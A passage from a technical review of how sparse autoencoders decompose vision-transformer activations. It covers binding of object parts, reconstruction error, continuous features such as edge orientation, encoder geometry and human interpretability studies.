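where $d$ is the distance and $c$ is the level at which the probability settles. On a second data set, COCO, the fitted values for DINOv3 were about 5.5 patches for $\lambda$ and 0.43 for $c$. CLIP showed a similar decline.

The decline itself is better established than its size. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. The level $c$ is also hard to interpret without the corresponding probability for patches of different objects at the same distance. One of Singal's probes is called linear, but it multiplies the two tokens number by number before weighting the products. Li and colleagues would call it quadratic, so its success does not contradict their findings.

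Singal also found that the probe groups a part with its object, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. The signal therefore records which patches belong together but not where the handle is attached, so it could stay the same if an object's parts traded places.

The work on binding does show how a dictionary might preserve a relation without an atom for it. If an SAE reconstructs the two tokens as $x \approx zD$ and $y \approx z'D$, the quadratic score becomes

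$$xWy^{\top} \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j \,\big(D_i W D_j^{\top}\big).$$

Each term combines an atom active on one token with an atom active on the other. No single atom would mean "same object", although the two codes together could determine whether the tokens belong to the same object. They can do so only if the binding information was not lost in the reconstruction error, and Li and colleagues found signs that this information occupies only a few dimensions.

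*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) proposes an SAE that estimates a shared part of each patch's code from neighbouring patches. This part varies smoothly across the image, so it is suited to representing what neighbouring patches have in common, and less obviously to representing where an ear is relative to a snout.

### When a relation becomes a direction

A model can also represent a relation between two objects as a single direction, which an SAE could in principle learn as an atom. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, found such directions in transformers they had fine-tuned to judge whether objects were the same. In the simpler task, each image contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the model had to decide whether they matched in both. In the harder task, each image contained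 two pairs of objects, and the model had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation, as when the objects differ within each pair. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

In CLIP's early layers, the patches of each object attended mainly to one another, most strongly in layer 3. Around layers 5 and 6, they began to attend to the other object. The early layers stored shape and colour in separate subspaces, so Lepori and colleagues could give one object the other's colour without changing its shape, and the model's judgement changed accordingly. From layer 5 onward, these transfers no longer worked reliably, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.

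Lepori and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the tokens of each pair in the harder task, which gave one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the model treat the pair as different, whatever its shapes and colours. Adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect. In deeper layers the probe could still decode the judgement from these tokens, but changing it there no longer reliably changed the model's answer. A probe may therefore detect a feature that the model no longer uses at that location.

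The comparison also seems to matter for learning the task. Transformers trained from scratch on the harder task stayed at chance (50.1% accuracy). Lepori and colleagues added one training loss that encouraged separate representations of shape and colour, and another that encouraged attention first within objects and then between them. Accuracy rose to 94.1% with both losses, but neither was enough alone.

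These results help explain why a relation may look quadratic in one layer and linear in another. Before the model compares two objects, the information is in two sets of tokens, and a readout has to combine them. After attention compares them, the model can store the result as a direction. An atom for "ear above snout" could arise in the same way. But the models in this experiment were trained on a task that required the comparison, mostly with simple artificial images, and "same" is not a spatial relation. The result shows that transformers can represent relations as directions, but not that DINOv2 does so for the parts of a dog in an ordinary photograph.

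### Several objects in one image

A token may also identify objects elsewhere in the photograph. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, using 16,288 images from COCO. In one task, each image contained either a cat or a dog, and either a chair or a couch. A linear probe had to identify the animal from the animal's own tokens or from the furniture's. All four combinations were equally common, so the probe could not guess the animal from the type of furniture.

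Khajuria and colleagues measured how much the objects' tokens mix by dividing the probe's accuracy on the other object's tokens by its accuracy on the object's own tokens. If the probe identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time from the animal's tokens and 75% of the time from the furniture's tokens, the ratio is 0.83. In this example, a ratio of 0.56 would mean no mixing, since guessing between two animals gives 50% accuracy.

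An object's tokens could be used to identify other objects far more accurately than guessing. The transformers mixed information about different objects more than a version of CLIP with a convolutional network did. The class token favoured the main objects, and in every model except a large CLIP, it represented background objects poorly.

The first step of the rearrangement argument therefore fails in ordinary photographs as well as in anagrams. But mixing between tokens doesn't show that the features are sensitive to arrangement, only that they could be, because a token on the couch may indicate only that there is a cat somewhere in the image.

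### Tracing class-token features to patches

If class-token features encode arrangement, breaking them down into patch features might show how. Gu and colleagues attempt such a breakdown with a method called RecSAEI, the same method they use to turn altered patch tokens back into pictures. They train one SAE on the patch tokens of DINOv3's second-to-last layer and another on the class token of its last layer, then connect the two in five steps:

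1. Choose a class-token feature with activation $y_c$, and compute the gradient $g_p$, which shows how a small change to patch token $p$ would affect it.
2. Keep the smallest set of patches $\mathcal{P}$ that accounts for at least 80% of the total size of these gradients.
3. Score every patch feature $k$ by its activation $z_{p,k}$ multiplied by the effect of its direction $w_k$ on the class-token feature:

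$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \big|\, z_{p,k}\,(g_p^{\top} w_k)\,\big| .$$

4. Keep the $K$ features with the highest scores, and shift each selected patch token along a weighted combination of their directions.
5. Run the altered tokens through the final block and decode them into an image.

The absolute values prevent opposite effects from cancelling. If a patch feature has an activation of 2 on two patches, and its effects there are 0.5 and −0.5, its score is 2 rather than 0.

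Gu and colleagues tested the method on 128 class-token features, with five bird photographs for each. When they re-encoded the altered pictures, the feature had moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% when they altered single patch features and measured those. With 32 or more patch features, the method changed the chosen class-token feature more selectively than following the full gradient did. The effect levelled off at about 128 patch features out of 16,384.

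This is good evidence that a modest number of patch features can control a class-token feature. In one example, the alteration turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. In another, from a set of car photographs, it made the headlights taller and brighter. The highest-scoring patch feature in one decomposition was an "Elsewhere" feature, so patches outside the bird also contributed.

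The breakdown does not show how the parts fit together, though. The score adds up each patch feature's influence over all positions, so the resulting list doesn't record where the features occur, much like PatchSAE's counts. The alteration varies from patch to patch, but it follows each photograph's existing arrangement. RecSAEI also begins only one block before the class token it explains. If the middle blocks combine an ear and a snout, as Doshi and colleagues' masking experiments suggest, the patch features in the second-to-last layer may already depend on that combination. Tracing a class-token feature back to those patch features would miss the step where arrangement first affected them.

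### Whole-object features in late layers

Defenders of SAEs can reply that features for whole objects do appear in late layers. Järve and colleagues cite many earlier studies in which early layers represent colours and textures and later layers represent objects and classes. Olson and colleagues found features for groups such as whales and woodwind instruments in DINOv2. *SALVE* (2025) reports features in a ViT-B/16 that are specific to one class, such as churches or English springer spaniels. Its saliency maps, which show the image regions that influence a feature, highlight the church building and the dog.

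These features are evidence that a network has class information, but it can have that information without using the arrangement of parts. For example, a BagNet's pooled activations distinguish many ImageNet classes. An SAE trained on those activations could contain an English springer feature, even though the network cannot relate the dog's head to its legs. A saliency map that covers the dog doesn't show that a feature encodes arrangement, because a feature that responds only to fur could produce the same map. The class-token features that Gu and colleagues illustrate include neck colour and headlight shape, so a class-token feature need not describe a whole object.

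The defenders have a better argument in models that score well on anagrams. In EVA-CLIP's last layers, as Doshi and colleagues found, sharing the same pieces no longer makes the activations for two different animals more similar. Suppose an SAE gave both images of a pair the same code, and therefore the same reconstruction $\hat a$. Whatever $\hat a$ is, the errors for the two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy

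$$\lVert a_1-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lVert a_2-\hat a\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2 .$$

For two unrelated activations, the squared distance on the right averages twice the variance. If both had the same code, the average error would therefore be at least half the variance, which would limit $R^2$ to 50% on such pairs. An SAE that explains 80 or 90% of the variance on these images must give the two arrangements different codes.

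At least some late features in such a model must therefore respond to arrangement, directly or through its consequences, provided the SAE reconstructs the painted animals about as well as the photographs it was trained on. But the feature that differs may simply be "wolf", which would reflect the outcome of the model's shape processing without showing which relations between the parts led to it. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that in a test image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the individual cars, while the later layers increasingly grouped them as one class. A patch's position also became harder to read from its token in the deeper layers.

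Most features that describe parts come from patch tokens. Han and colleagues summarise earlier work on vision transformers as finding that SAEs capture object parts and textures from these tokens. It is therefore more informative to ask whether such features preserve the arrangement of parts in the middle layers, where the model appears to use it, than whether a late layer contains a wolf feature.

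### The missing experiment

A short search found no study that inserts SAE reconstructions into a model and then measures CSS or a similar score, and none that compares SAE features on intact and scrambled objects. Doshi and colleagues tested keeping only the most active units in each layer, but this prunes the network's own neurons instead of replacing its activations with sums of features from a learned dictionary. Good ImageNet performance with SAE reconstructions wouldn't show that the features encode arrangement either, because BagNets do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of image patches.

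The experiment would be fairly simple on DINOv2-B/14. Researchers would train SAEs before, within and after the middle blocks, replace the activations at one of these points with that SAE's reconstructions, and measure CSS on the larger set of 1,440 anagram pairs. With that many pairs, chance would shift a score near 60% by less than three percentage points.

The reconstructions must cover every token, but not every SAE is trained on all of them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trains its SAE on patch tokens and discards the class token and the registers. If researchers inserted only reconstructed patch tokens in a late layer, the original class token might already contain the answer, and CSS would then remain high no matter how much information the dictionary had lost.

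Any general loss of accuracy lowers CSS sharply, because CSS requires correct answers to both images in a pair. If the two answers are independent, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% on single images lowers CSS from 64% to 49%. A fall in CSS alone would therefore not show that the dictionary had lost arrangement. For comparison, researchers would need to measure how far CSS falls when they add random errors to the activations until accuracy on ordinary photographs drops as much as it does with the dictionary. They should also count how often the model gives the same answer to both images in a pair. Losing arrangement should produce this mistake, whereas random errors would often produce two different wrong answers.

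Testing individual features requires a separate comparison of three images: a wolf, an elephant made of the same pieces, and another wolf made of different pieces. A feature with average activations of 6, 0.5 and 5.8 on these images depends on the animal, while one with activations of 4, 4 and 1 depends on the pieces. Some features in a large dictionary will fit the first pattern by chance, so researchers should select features on half of the pairs and test them on the other half. Running the same comparison on a BagNet would show how much the seams between pieces can change a feature's activation without any information about the whole animal.

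Removing the selected features would then show whether the model uses them. If this lowers CSS much more than removing equally active features that follow the pieces, the model depends on the features that are sensitive to arrangement. If CSS stays high after reconstruction but no small group of features accounts for it, the arrangement may be spread over many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes something similar for years and days of the week, where each feature covers a small range of values and only the group captures how the values are related. If CSS drops sharply after reconstruction while the model still recognises ordinary photographs, the information about arrangement was in the reconstruction error.

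## What sparse dictionaries leave out or break up

A sparse dictionary can fail to capture part of an activation, leaving it in the reconstruction error. It can also reproduce an activation well but split one property among so many atoms that nobody looking through the dictionary would recognise it. Reconstruction error can make a model perform worse when it runs on the reconstructions, while splitting mainly makes the features harder to interpret.

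### What remains after the sum

Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the error, $a = \hat a + r$. If a later layer computes the dot product of the activation with its weights $w$, replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ changes the result by $r \cdot w$. The SAE's training loss depends on $r$ only through its length, so a short error can have a large effect. Suppose the activation is (10, 0.5) and the reconstruction is (10, 0). The error accounts for only 0.25% of the activation's squared length, but if the next layer's weights are (1, 40), its result falls from 30 to 10.

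*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measures such effects in a CLIP model with 32 × 32 pixel patches. The researchers used the loss-recovery test described earlier, replacing one MLP block's output with its reconstruction or with zeros.

| Block and active atoms | Variance explained | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
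| Block 0, 57 atoms | 89.2% | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.4% |
| Block 1, 250 atoms | 81.7% | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% |
| Block 1, 1,479 atoms | 98.4% | 3.415 | 3.477 | 16.309 | 99.5% |

The percentage of loss recovered is about the same in the first two rows, but reconstructing block 0 raises the loss by 0.09, while reconstructing block 1 raises it by 1.11. An increase of 1.11 means the model's probability for the correct answer typically falls to a third. The percentage doesn't show this difference because setting block 1 to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Reducing the increase to 0.06 takes 1,479 active atoms, nearly twice the 768 numbers they describe.

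The error in block 1 is clearly harmful, but it may not all be lost information. Reconstruction can also produce activations unlike any that later layers received in training. Comparing the error's effect with that of a random error of the same length would help separate these explanations.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains linear ImageNet classifiers on SAE codes. For SAEs with a strong sparsity penalty, accuracy improved when the researchers skipped the step that sets most entries of the code to zero, so the discarded entries contained information about the image's class. The full code's accuracy is unsurprising, because before that step the encoder has only applied a linear map, which can preserve everything in the activation.

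An average over tokens can also hide which tokens an SAE reconstructs poorly. Ro and colleagues report that, across twelve vision models, SAEs with about 30 active atoms per token leave between 3.0% (a SigLIP 2 model) and 21.5% (a DeiT3 model) of the variance unexplained. In the largest DINOv2 model, the unexplained variance is 6.2% for all tokens and 0.2% for outlier tokens, while the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions is 0.912. A token with that similarity loses at least $1 - 0.912^2$, or about 17%, of its squared length. The most likely reason the overall figure is so much lower is that long outlier tokens, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, account for much of the variance. If so, ordinary patches, including those that show an ear or a snout, lose more than the 6.2% figure suggests.

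Language models are an extreme case. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers models in which a single direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share of the total. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

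Tokens that carry information about the whole image may be harder to reconstruct. When Varma and colleagues trained SAEs only on the registers or only on the outliers of small DINOv2 models, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original tokens. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores for outliers that Ro and colleagues report, but the small model may not have true outliers. Four registers per image also provide far fewer training examples than 256 patches, which could explain part of the low score.

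How much error is acceptable depends on the task. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear models trained on the original activations. Classification and segmentation got little worse until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only down to an $R^2$ of about 0.9. An SAE with an $R^2$ of 0.8 could still hurt classification, because it can lose one property completely, while rounding spreads its errors widely. None of the three tasks depends specifically on how an object's parts are arranged, so the tolerable error for configural shape is unknown.

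### Features that are always active

SAEs rely on each feature being absent from most inputs. Position is never absent, because every patch token comes from somewhere in the image.

In the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 atoms, Fel and colleagues found three that are weakly active across the entire data set. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. On a token where all three are active, they use up three of the eight atoms that the SAE allows on average. There is no "top" atom, but the absence of "bottom" could convey the same information.

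Fel and colleagues also studied position without the dictionary, by training linear classifiers to identify a token's patch at each layer. The classifiers identified exact positions almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, but their accuracy then collapsed. The directions that encode position spread over many dimensions in early layers, but in the final layers they lay almost in a plane, which has room for one horizontal and one vertical coordinate. The position circuit described earlier, with its features for particular rows and columns, is also in the early layers of its model.

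Two coordinates would make parts convenient to compare, because subtracting one token's coordinates from another's gives the displacement between them. But every token has a value on both, so the coordinates are dense and continuous rather than sparse. By the time these coordinates emerge, the model has lost much of the detail about exact position. A few atoms for left, right and bottom may describe the late layers fairly well while explaining little about how earlier layers use position.

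The dictionary's geometry departs from the linear representation hypothesis in other ways. Its atoms point in similar directions more often than random atoms would, and they concentrate in fewer dimensions. Atoms that matter for the same task overlap especially strongly. Some pairs, such as the atoms for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Fel and colleagues take these pairs as evidence that DINOv2 represents opposites along a single axis.

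That is plausible, but SAEs favor such pairs because they cannot subtract an atom, so they need two to describe both ends of an axis. The overlaps could also come partly from training, because activations vary more in some directions and an SAE reduces its error most by placing many atoms there. How often two atoms are active together explains only 8% of the variance in how similar their directions are (a correlation of 0.28).

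### A circle cut into pieces

The orientation of an edge shows what a sparse code does to a continuous property. An edge between a light and a dark area can face in any direction from 0 to 360 degrees. A model could represent this orientation $\theta$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Suppose an SAE has $n$ atoms evenly spaced around the circle and can use only one at a time. If the nearest atom is an angle $\varphi$ away, the best strength for it is $\cos\varphi$, and the squared error is

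$$1 - \cos^2\varphi = \sin^2\varphi .$$

The error is largest halfway between two atoms, where it is $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ of the squared length, or about 15% with 8 atoms and 1% with 32. Averaged over all orientations, it is about 5% with 8 atoms and 0.3% with 32, so $R^2$ would rise from 95% to 99.7%.

The extra atoms improve reconstruction, but each covers a narrower range. One of the 32 might stand for "edge facing about 45 degrees", but none stands for orientation itself. The list of atoms also doesn't show that 45 degrees is close to 56 and far from 225, although you could work this out by comparing the atoms' directions.

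How finely the SAE divides the circle depends on how many atoms it can use at once. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every orientation exactly if two can be active together, because every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring atoms. But each atom would then be active for two thirds of all orientations, so the representation would not be very sparse.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 provide a real example, because each neuron, and each of the SAE features that Gorton found, covers only a slice of the orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that the neurons and SAE features are fragments of one continuous feature. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, replaces single atoms with blocks of $b$ directions and selects whole blocks:

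$$\hat a = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g , \qquad |S| \le k .$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains its $b$ coordinates, which can be negative. One version of the method computes $z_g$ for every block and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which variety of the concept is present.

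A single block with 16 dimensions was active for artificial curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. The researchers divided this loop into periodic components:

- 59% of the variance belonged to a component that repeats once per turn, like the circle in the example.
- 18% belonged to a component that repeats every 180 degrees.
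- 12% belonged to a component that repeats every 120 degrees.

The 180-degree component may explain why Olah and colleagues found some families of curve detectors that repeat after half a turn.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE atoms are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. Their claim about the method is well supported, since one block could represent what the SAE divided among many atoms. But denying that the network has this separation goes too far, because InceptionV1 itself has separate curve neurons, and later layers have separate weights for each of them. The pieces these atoms represent may be real units of the network's computation as well as parts of a larger whole.

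For DINOv3, where the correct features are unknown, the researchers compared dictionaries by the number of bits needed to describe an activation. Blocks save bits because there are fewer items to specify. With three directions per block, choosing 4 of 1,000 blocks takes about 35 bits, while choosing the same number of directions as 12 of 3,000 separate atoms takes about 110. The total also includes bits for the coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

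Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, as measured by the stable rank, which divides a block's total variation by the variation along its strongest dimension. This suggests that many of DINOv3's concepts need more than one direction, but only a few. However, the average is weak evidence about any particular concept, and the method assumes that activations divide into blocks.

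### Capture, shattering and dilution

A curved set with few dimensions, such as the orientation circle, is often called a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point, and the strengths of these atoms change smoothly along the manifold.
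- **Shattering:** different atoms cover different stretches and are rarely active together, as with the 8 or 32 atoms on the circle.
- **Dilution:** many redundant atoms overlap, several are active at each point, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

The researchers first used artificial data whose structure they knew. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on sparse sums of points from them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with around four active atoms. They shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with many more. Allowing more active atoms can therefore improve reconstruction but make the result harder to interpret.

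They then trained five types of SAE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts such as years, colours and days of the week. For each concept, they added the most useful atoms to a group one by one and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only when the group had far more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On average, the SAEs had diluted the manifolds. Among the atoms for the concept of years, some were active at ten-year intervals and others responded to the years of a single decade.

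This is good evidence for dilution in a language model, but the study did not test a vision model. In InceptionV1, a vision model, the separate atoms for curves look more like shattering. The toy results suggest that the outcome depends on the number of active atoms, so it could differ even between two SAEs trained on the same vision model.

Good reconstruction implies that the manifold is still present in the codes of all its atoms together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover such groups from the patterns of activity. They recorded each atom as $s_i = 1$ if it was active and $-1$ if it was not, and fitted the model

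$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, after allowing for the other atoms. Either sign can suggest that two atoms belong to the same manifold, because atoms that jointly capture a manifold are active together, while those that shatter it tend to be active separately. Searching for strong couplings recovered the groups of atoms for temperature and colour in Llama. The researchers nonetheless describe the approach as unreliable, because atoms that belong to several manifolds make the groups harder to separate.

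### What each encoder can isolate

Which features an SAE finds also depends on its encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that common encoders work in two steps. They apply a linear map to the activation, which gives a list of numbers $v$, and then replace $v$ with the nearest point in a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2 .$$

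For a ReLU encoder, the permitted set contains every list without negative numbers. A TopK encoder also requires at most $k$ nonzero numbers, which changes the region of activation space where an atom can be active.

A ReLU atom with weights $w_i$ and offset $e_i$ is active when $w_i \cdot a + e_i > 0$, which means that $a$ lies on one side of a flat boundary. The atom can therefore single out a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

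Under TopK, an atom is active when its value is positive and among the $k$ largest. If we ignore offsets, doubling the activation doubles all the values and leaves their order unchanged. The region where an atom is active therefore consists of cones that start at the origin, so the atom can separate concepts by direction but not by length. Using a fixed $k$ also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of atoms.

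Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU atom can isolate the farthest concept with a threshold of 2.5, but no flat boundary can isolate the middle one. A TopK encoder without offsets cannot separate any of the three. Either SAE may still reconstruct all three accurately. These limits apply to what a single atom can represent and may not apply to groups of atoms.

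Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters, each representing a concept. They scored atoms with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In two dimensions, the best ReLU atom scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

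They also designed an SAE called SpaDE that avoids both limits. It compares the activation with a learned prototype $W_i$ for each atom:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(a, W)\big), \qquad d_i = \lVert a - W_i \rVert^2 .$$

Sparsemax turns these scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one, many of them exactly zero. So an atom is active when the activation is close to its prototype compared with the other prototypes, and the number of active atoms can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test.

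Hindupur and colleagues trained each type of SAE with 200 atoms on DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's atoms matched individual classes best, with a perfect F1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. This confirms that the choice of encoder affects the features found in a real vision model. It is weaker evidence about the geometry of DINOv2's own concepts, because the test measures agreement with human class labels. SpaDE is also built on the assumption that concepts are separated by distance.

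### Categories and subcategories

If no encoder suits every kind of concept, researchers can choose one for the structure they expect. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses matching pursuit, which selects one atom at a time, for concepts that form a hierarchy. The paper assumes that concepts on different levels have perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level may overlap. The activation for a rabbit image might contain an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "rabbit" direction, and the "rabbit" direction might overlap with the one for "fox".

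In such data, every rabbit is an animal, so an ordinary SAE can use one fewer active atom by including "animal" in the "rabbit" atom. The general "animal" atom then stays inactive on rabbits and no longer covers all animals. This effect, called feature absorption, appeared in ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs in the test on artificial data described earlier. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between subcategories. Even matching pursuit lost some of the structure once the overlap within a level became too strong.

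After each step of matching pursuit, the remaining part of the activation is perpendicular to the atom just used. On real models, the SAE that uses matching pursuit learned a dictionary whose atoms overlapped more overall than those of other SAEs, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. It also achieved a higher $R^2$ with the same number of active atoms on SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained with labels.

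The better reconstruction shows that the encoder uses its atoms efficiently, but not that the atoms form a hierarchy. The researchers do not claim that matching pursuit is superior in general. The method never revises an earlier choice, and it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy. They also study a hierarchy of categories rather than parts. An eye is part of a face but not a kind of face, so separating "animal" from "rabbit" doesn't help represent where the eye is.

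### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose a more radical alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction, and its strength has no upper limit. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, a concept is a landmark, called an archetype, or a region between several archetypes. Archetypes belong to groups, and an activation is the sum of one weighted average from each of a few groups:

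$$a = \sum_{i \in S} z_i A_i, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 .$$

The rows of $A_i$ are the archetypes of group $i$, $z_i$ contains their weights, and $S$ is the small set of active groups. One group might contribute 90% "rabbit" and 10% "fox", while another contributes 70% "left" and 30% "right". Each group's contribution stays within the region whose corners are its archetypes. The set of all sums that take one point from each region is called the Minkowski sum of the regions, which gives the hypothesis its name.

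The main theoretical argument comes from attention. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies in the region whose corners are those vectors. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, so its output lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped regions. This holds for a single attention layer, but the model computes new value vectors for each image, so the corners move. The argument therefore doesn't establish a set of archetypes that all images share. The residual connection and MLP block that follow may also not preserve the structure.

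Fel and colleagues present three observations from DINOv2 as preliminary support. All three fit the hypothesis, but each has a simpler possible explanation.

Straight lines between two tokens quickly move away from real activations, while paths that step between nearby tokens stay close to them. Any curved set of data would behave this way, and the stepwise paths pass through real activations by construction. The result even conflicts with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if tokens use different groups of archetypes or occupy a small part of the permitted region.

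Ten archetypes per image can reconstruct the image's tokens with lower error than the SAE does. But Fel and colleagues also found that the tokens of a single image vary mainly along a few dimensions. Ten archetypes chosen for one image may do well for that reason alone, while the SAE needs one dictionary for all images.

Finally, archetypes tended to be active together in groups. The hypothesis predicts such groups, but they could also arise because some things often appear together in photographs. Fel and colleagues say that several kinds of geometry could produce these patterns and that their results do not prove the hypothesis.

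If the hypothesis were true, strengthening a feature would help only until the activation reached the archetype, and pushing further would move it outside the region the model uses. One layer's activations would also not be enough, in general, to identify the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions, and also of three line segments, so someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell which shapes had produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might provide the missing information.

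### From geometry to the shape of an object

The evidence that visual concepts can occupy several dimensions is fairly strong, especially for curves. It is much less certain whether this evidence applies to the shape of whole objects, though a few features are closely related to it.

In the DINOv2 dictionary, the 50 atoms most important for segmentation are all active along the borders of objects, such as the edges of ears and towers. Together, their activation maps could trace an entire outline. But each atom may respond only to a short stretch of border, in which case no single atom represents the whole outline, and it exists only in the positions of the active tokens.

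In DINOv3, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found a block that is active on the faces of rabbits, with different parts for the nose and the eyes. The block could encode where a patch belongs on the face, which would be a step towards describing how parts are arranged. It could equally encode what the patch looks like, because noses and eyes look different wherever they are. Testing the block on a picture with the nose above the eyes would help distinguish these possibilities.

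The evidence is better for a block that follows lighting. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun, and the block's strength followed the scene's brightness. Because they controlled the light directly, this result depends much less on interpreting selected photographs.

Cells in V4, an area of the brain's visual system, respond to the curvature of a contour together with its position on the object. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues predict that deeper layers of vision models contain blocks that do the same. Such a block could represent how the pieces of an outline fit together, but so far their evidence for continuous curve features comes from an early stage of InceptionV1.

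## How decompositions are tested, and which features the tests favour

Researchers test separately whether people can understand a dictionary's features, whether the model uses them, and whether a second training run would find them again. A small reconstruction error doesn't establish any of these, and a feature can pass one test and fail another. The insertion tests and CDS described earlier test only where a feature's evidence lies and whether that location is stable.

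### Clicking and describing

In the 2023 neuron study, participants chose which of two photographs activated a neuron more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) show in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can partly solve this task by elimination. They repeated it on two of the models but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Chance was 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because the weakly activating images still showed them what the neuron does not respond to strongly. In the original study, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer.

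Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a second photograph. They trained TopK SAEs on the patch tokens of six transformers. From each model, they selected the three features that contributed most to its classification of each of 559 ImageNet images, using the same images for all six models. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine of the images that activated it most, and a RISE heat map for each. They either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

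The click score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the new image's heat map. If $p$ is the share of pixels whose values are no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the map's mean value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If 70% of the pixels are at or below the mean, a click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

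Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the peaks of the nine heat maps. It averages 0.19 when descriptions are paired with crops for a different feature. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

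| Model | Click score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
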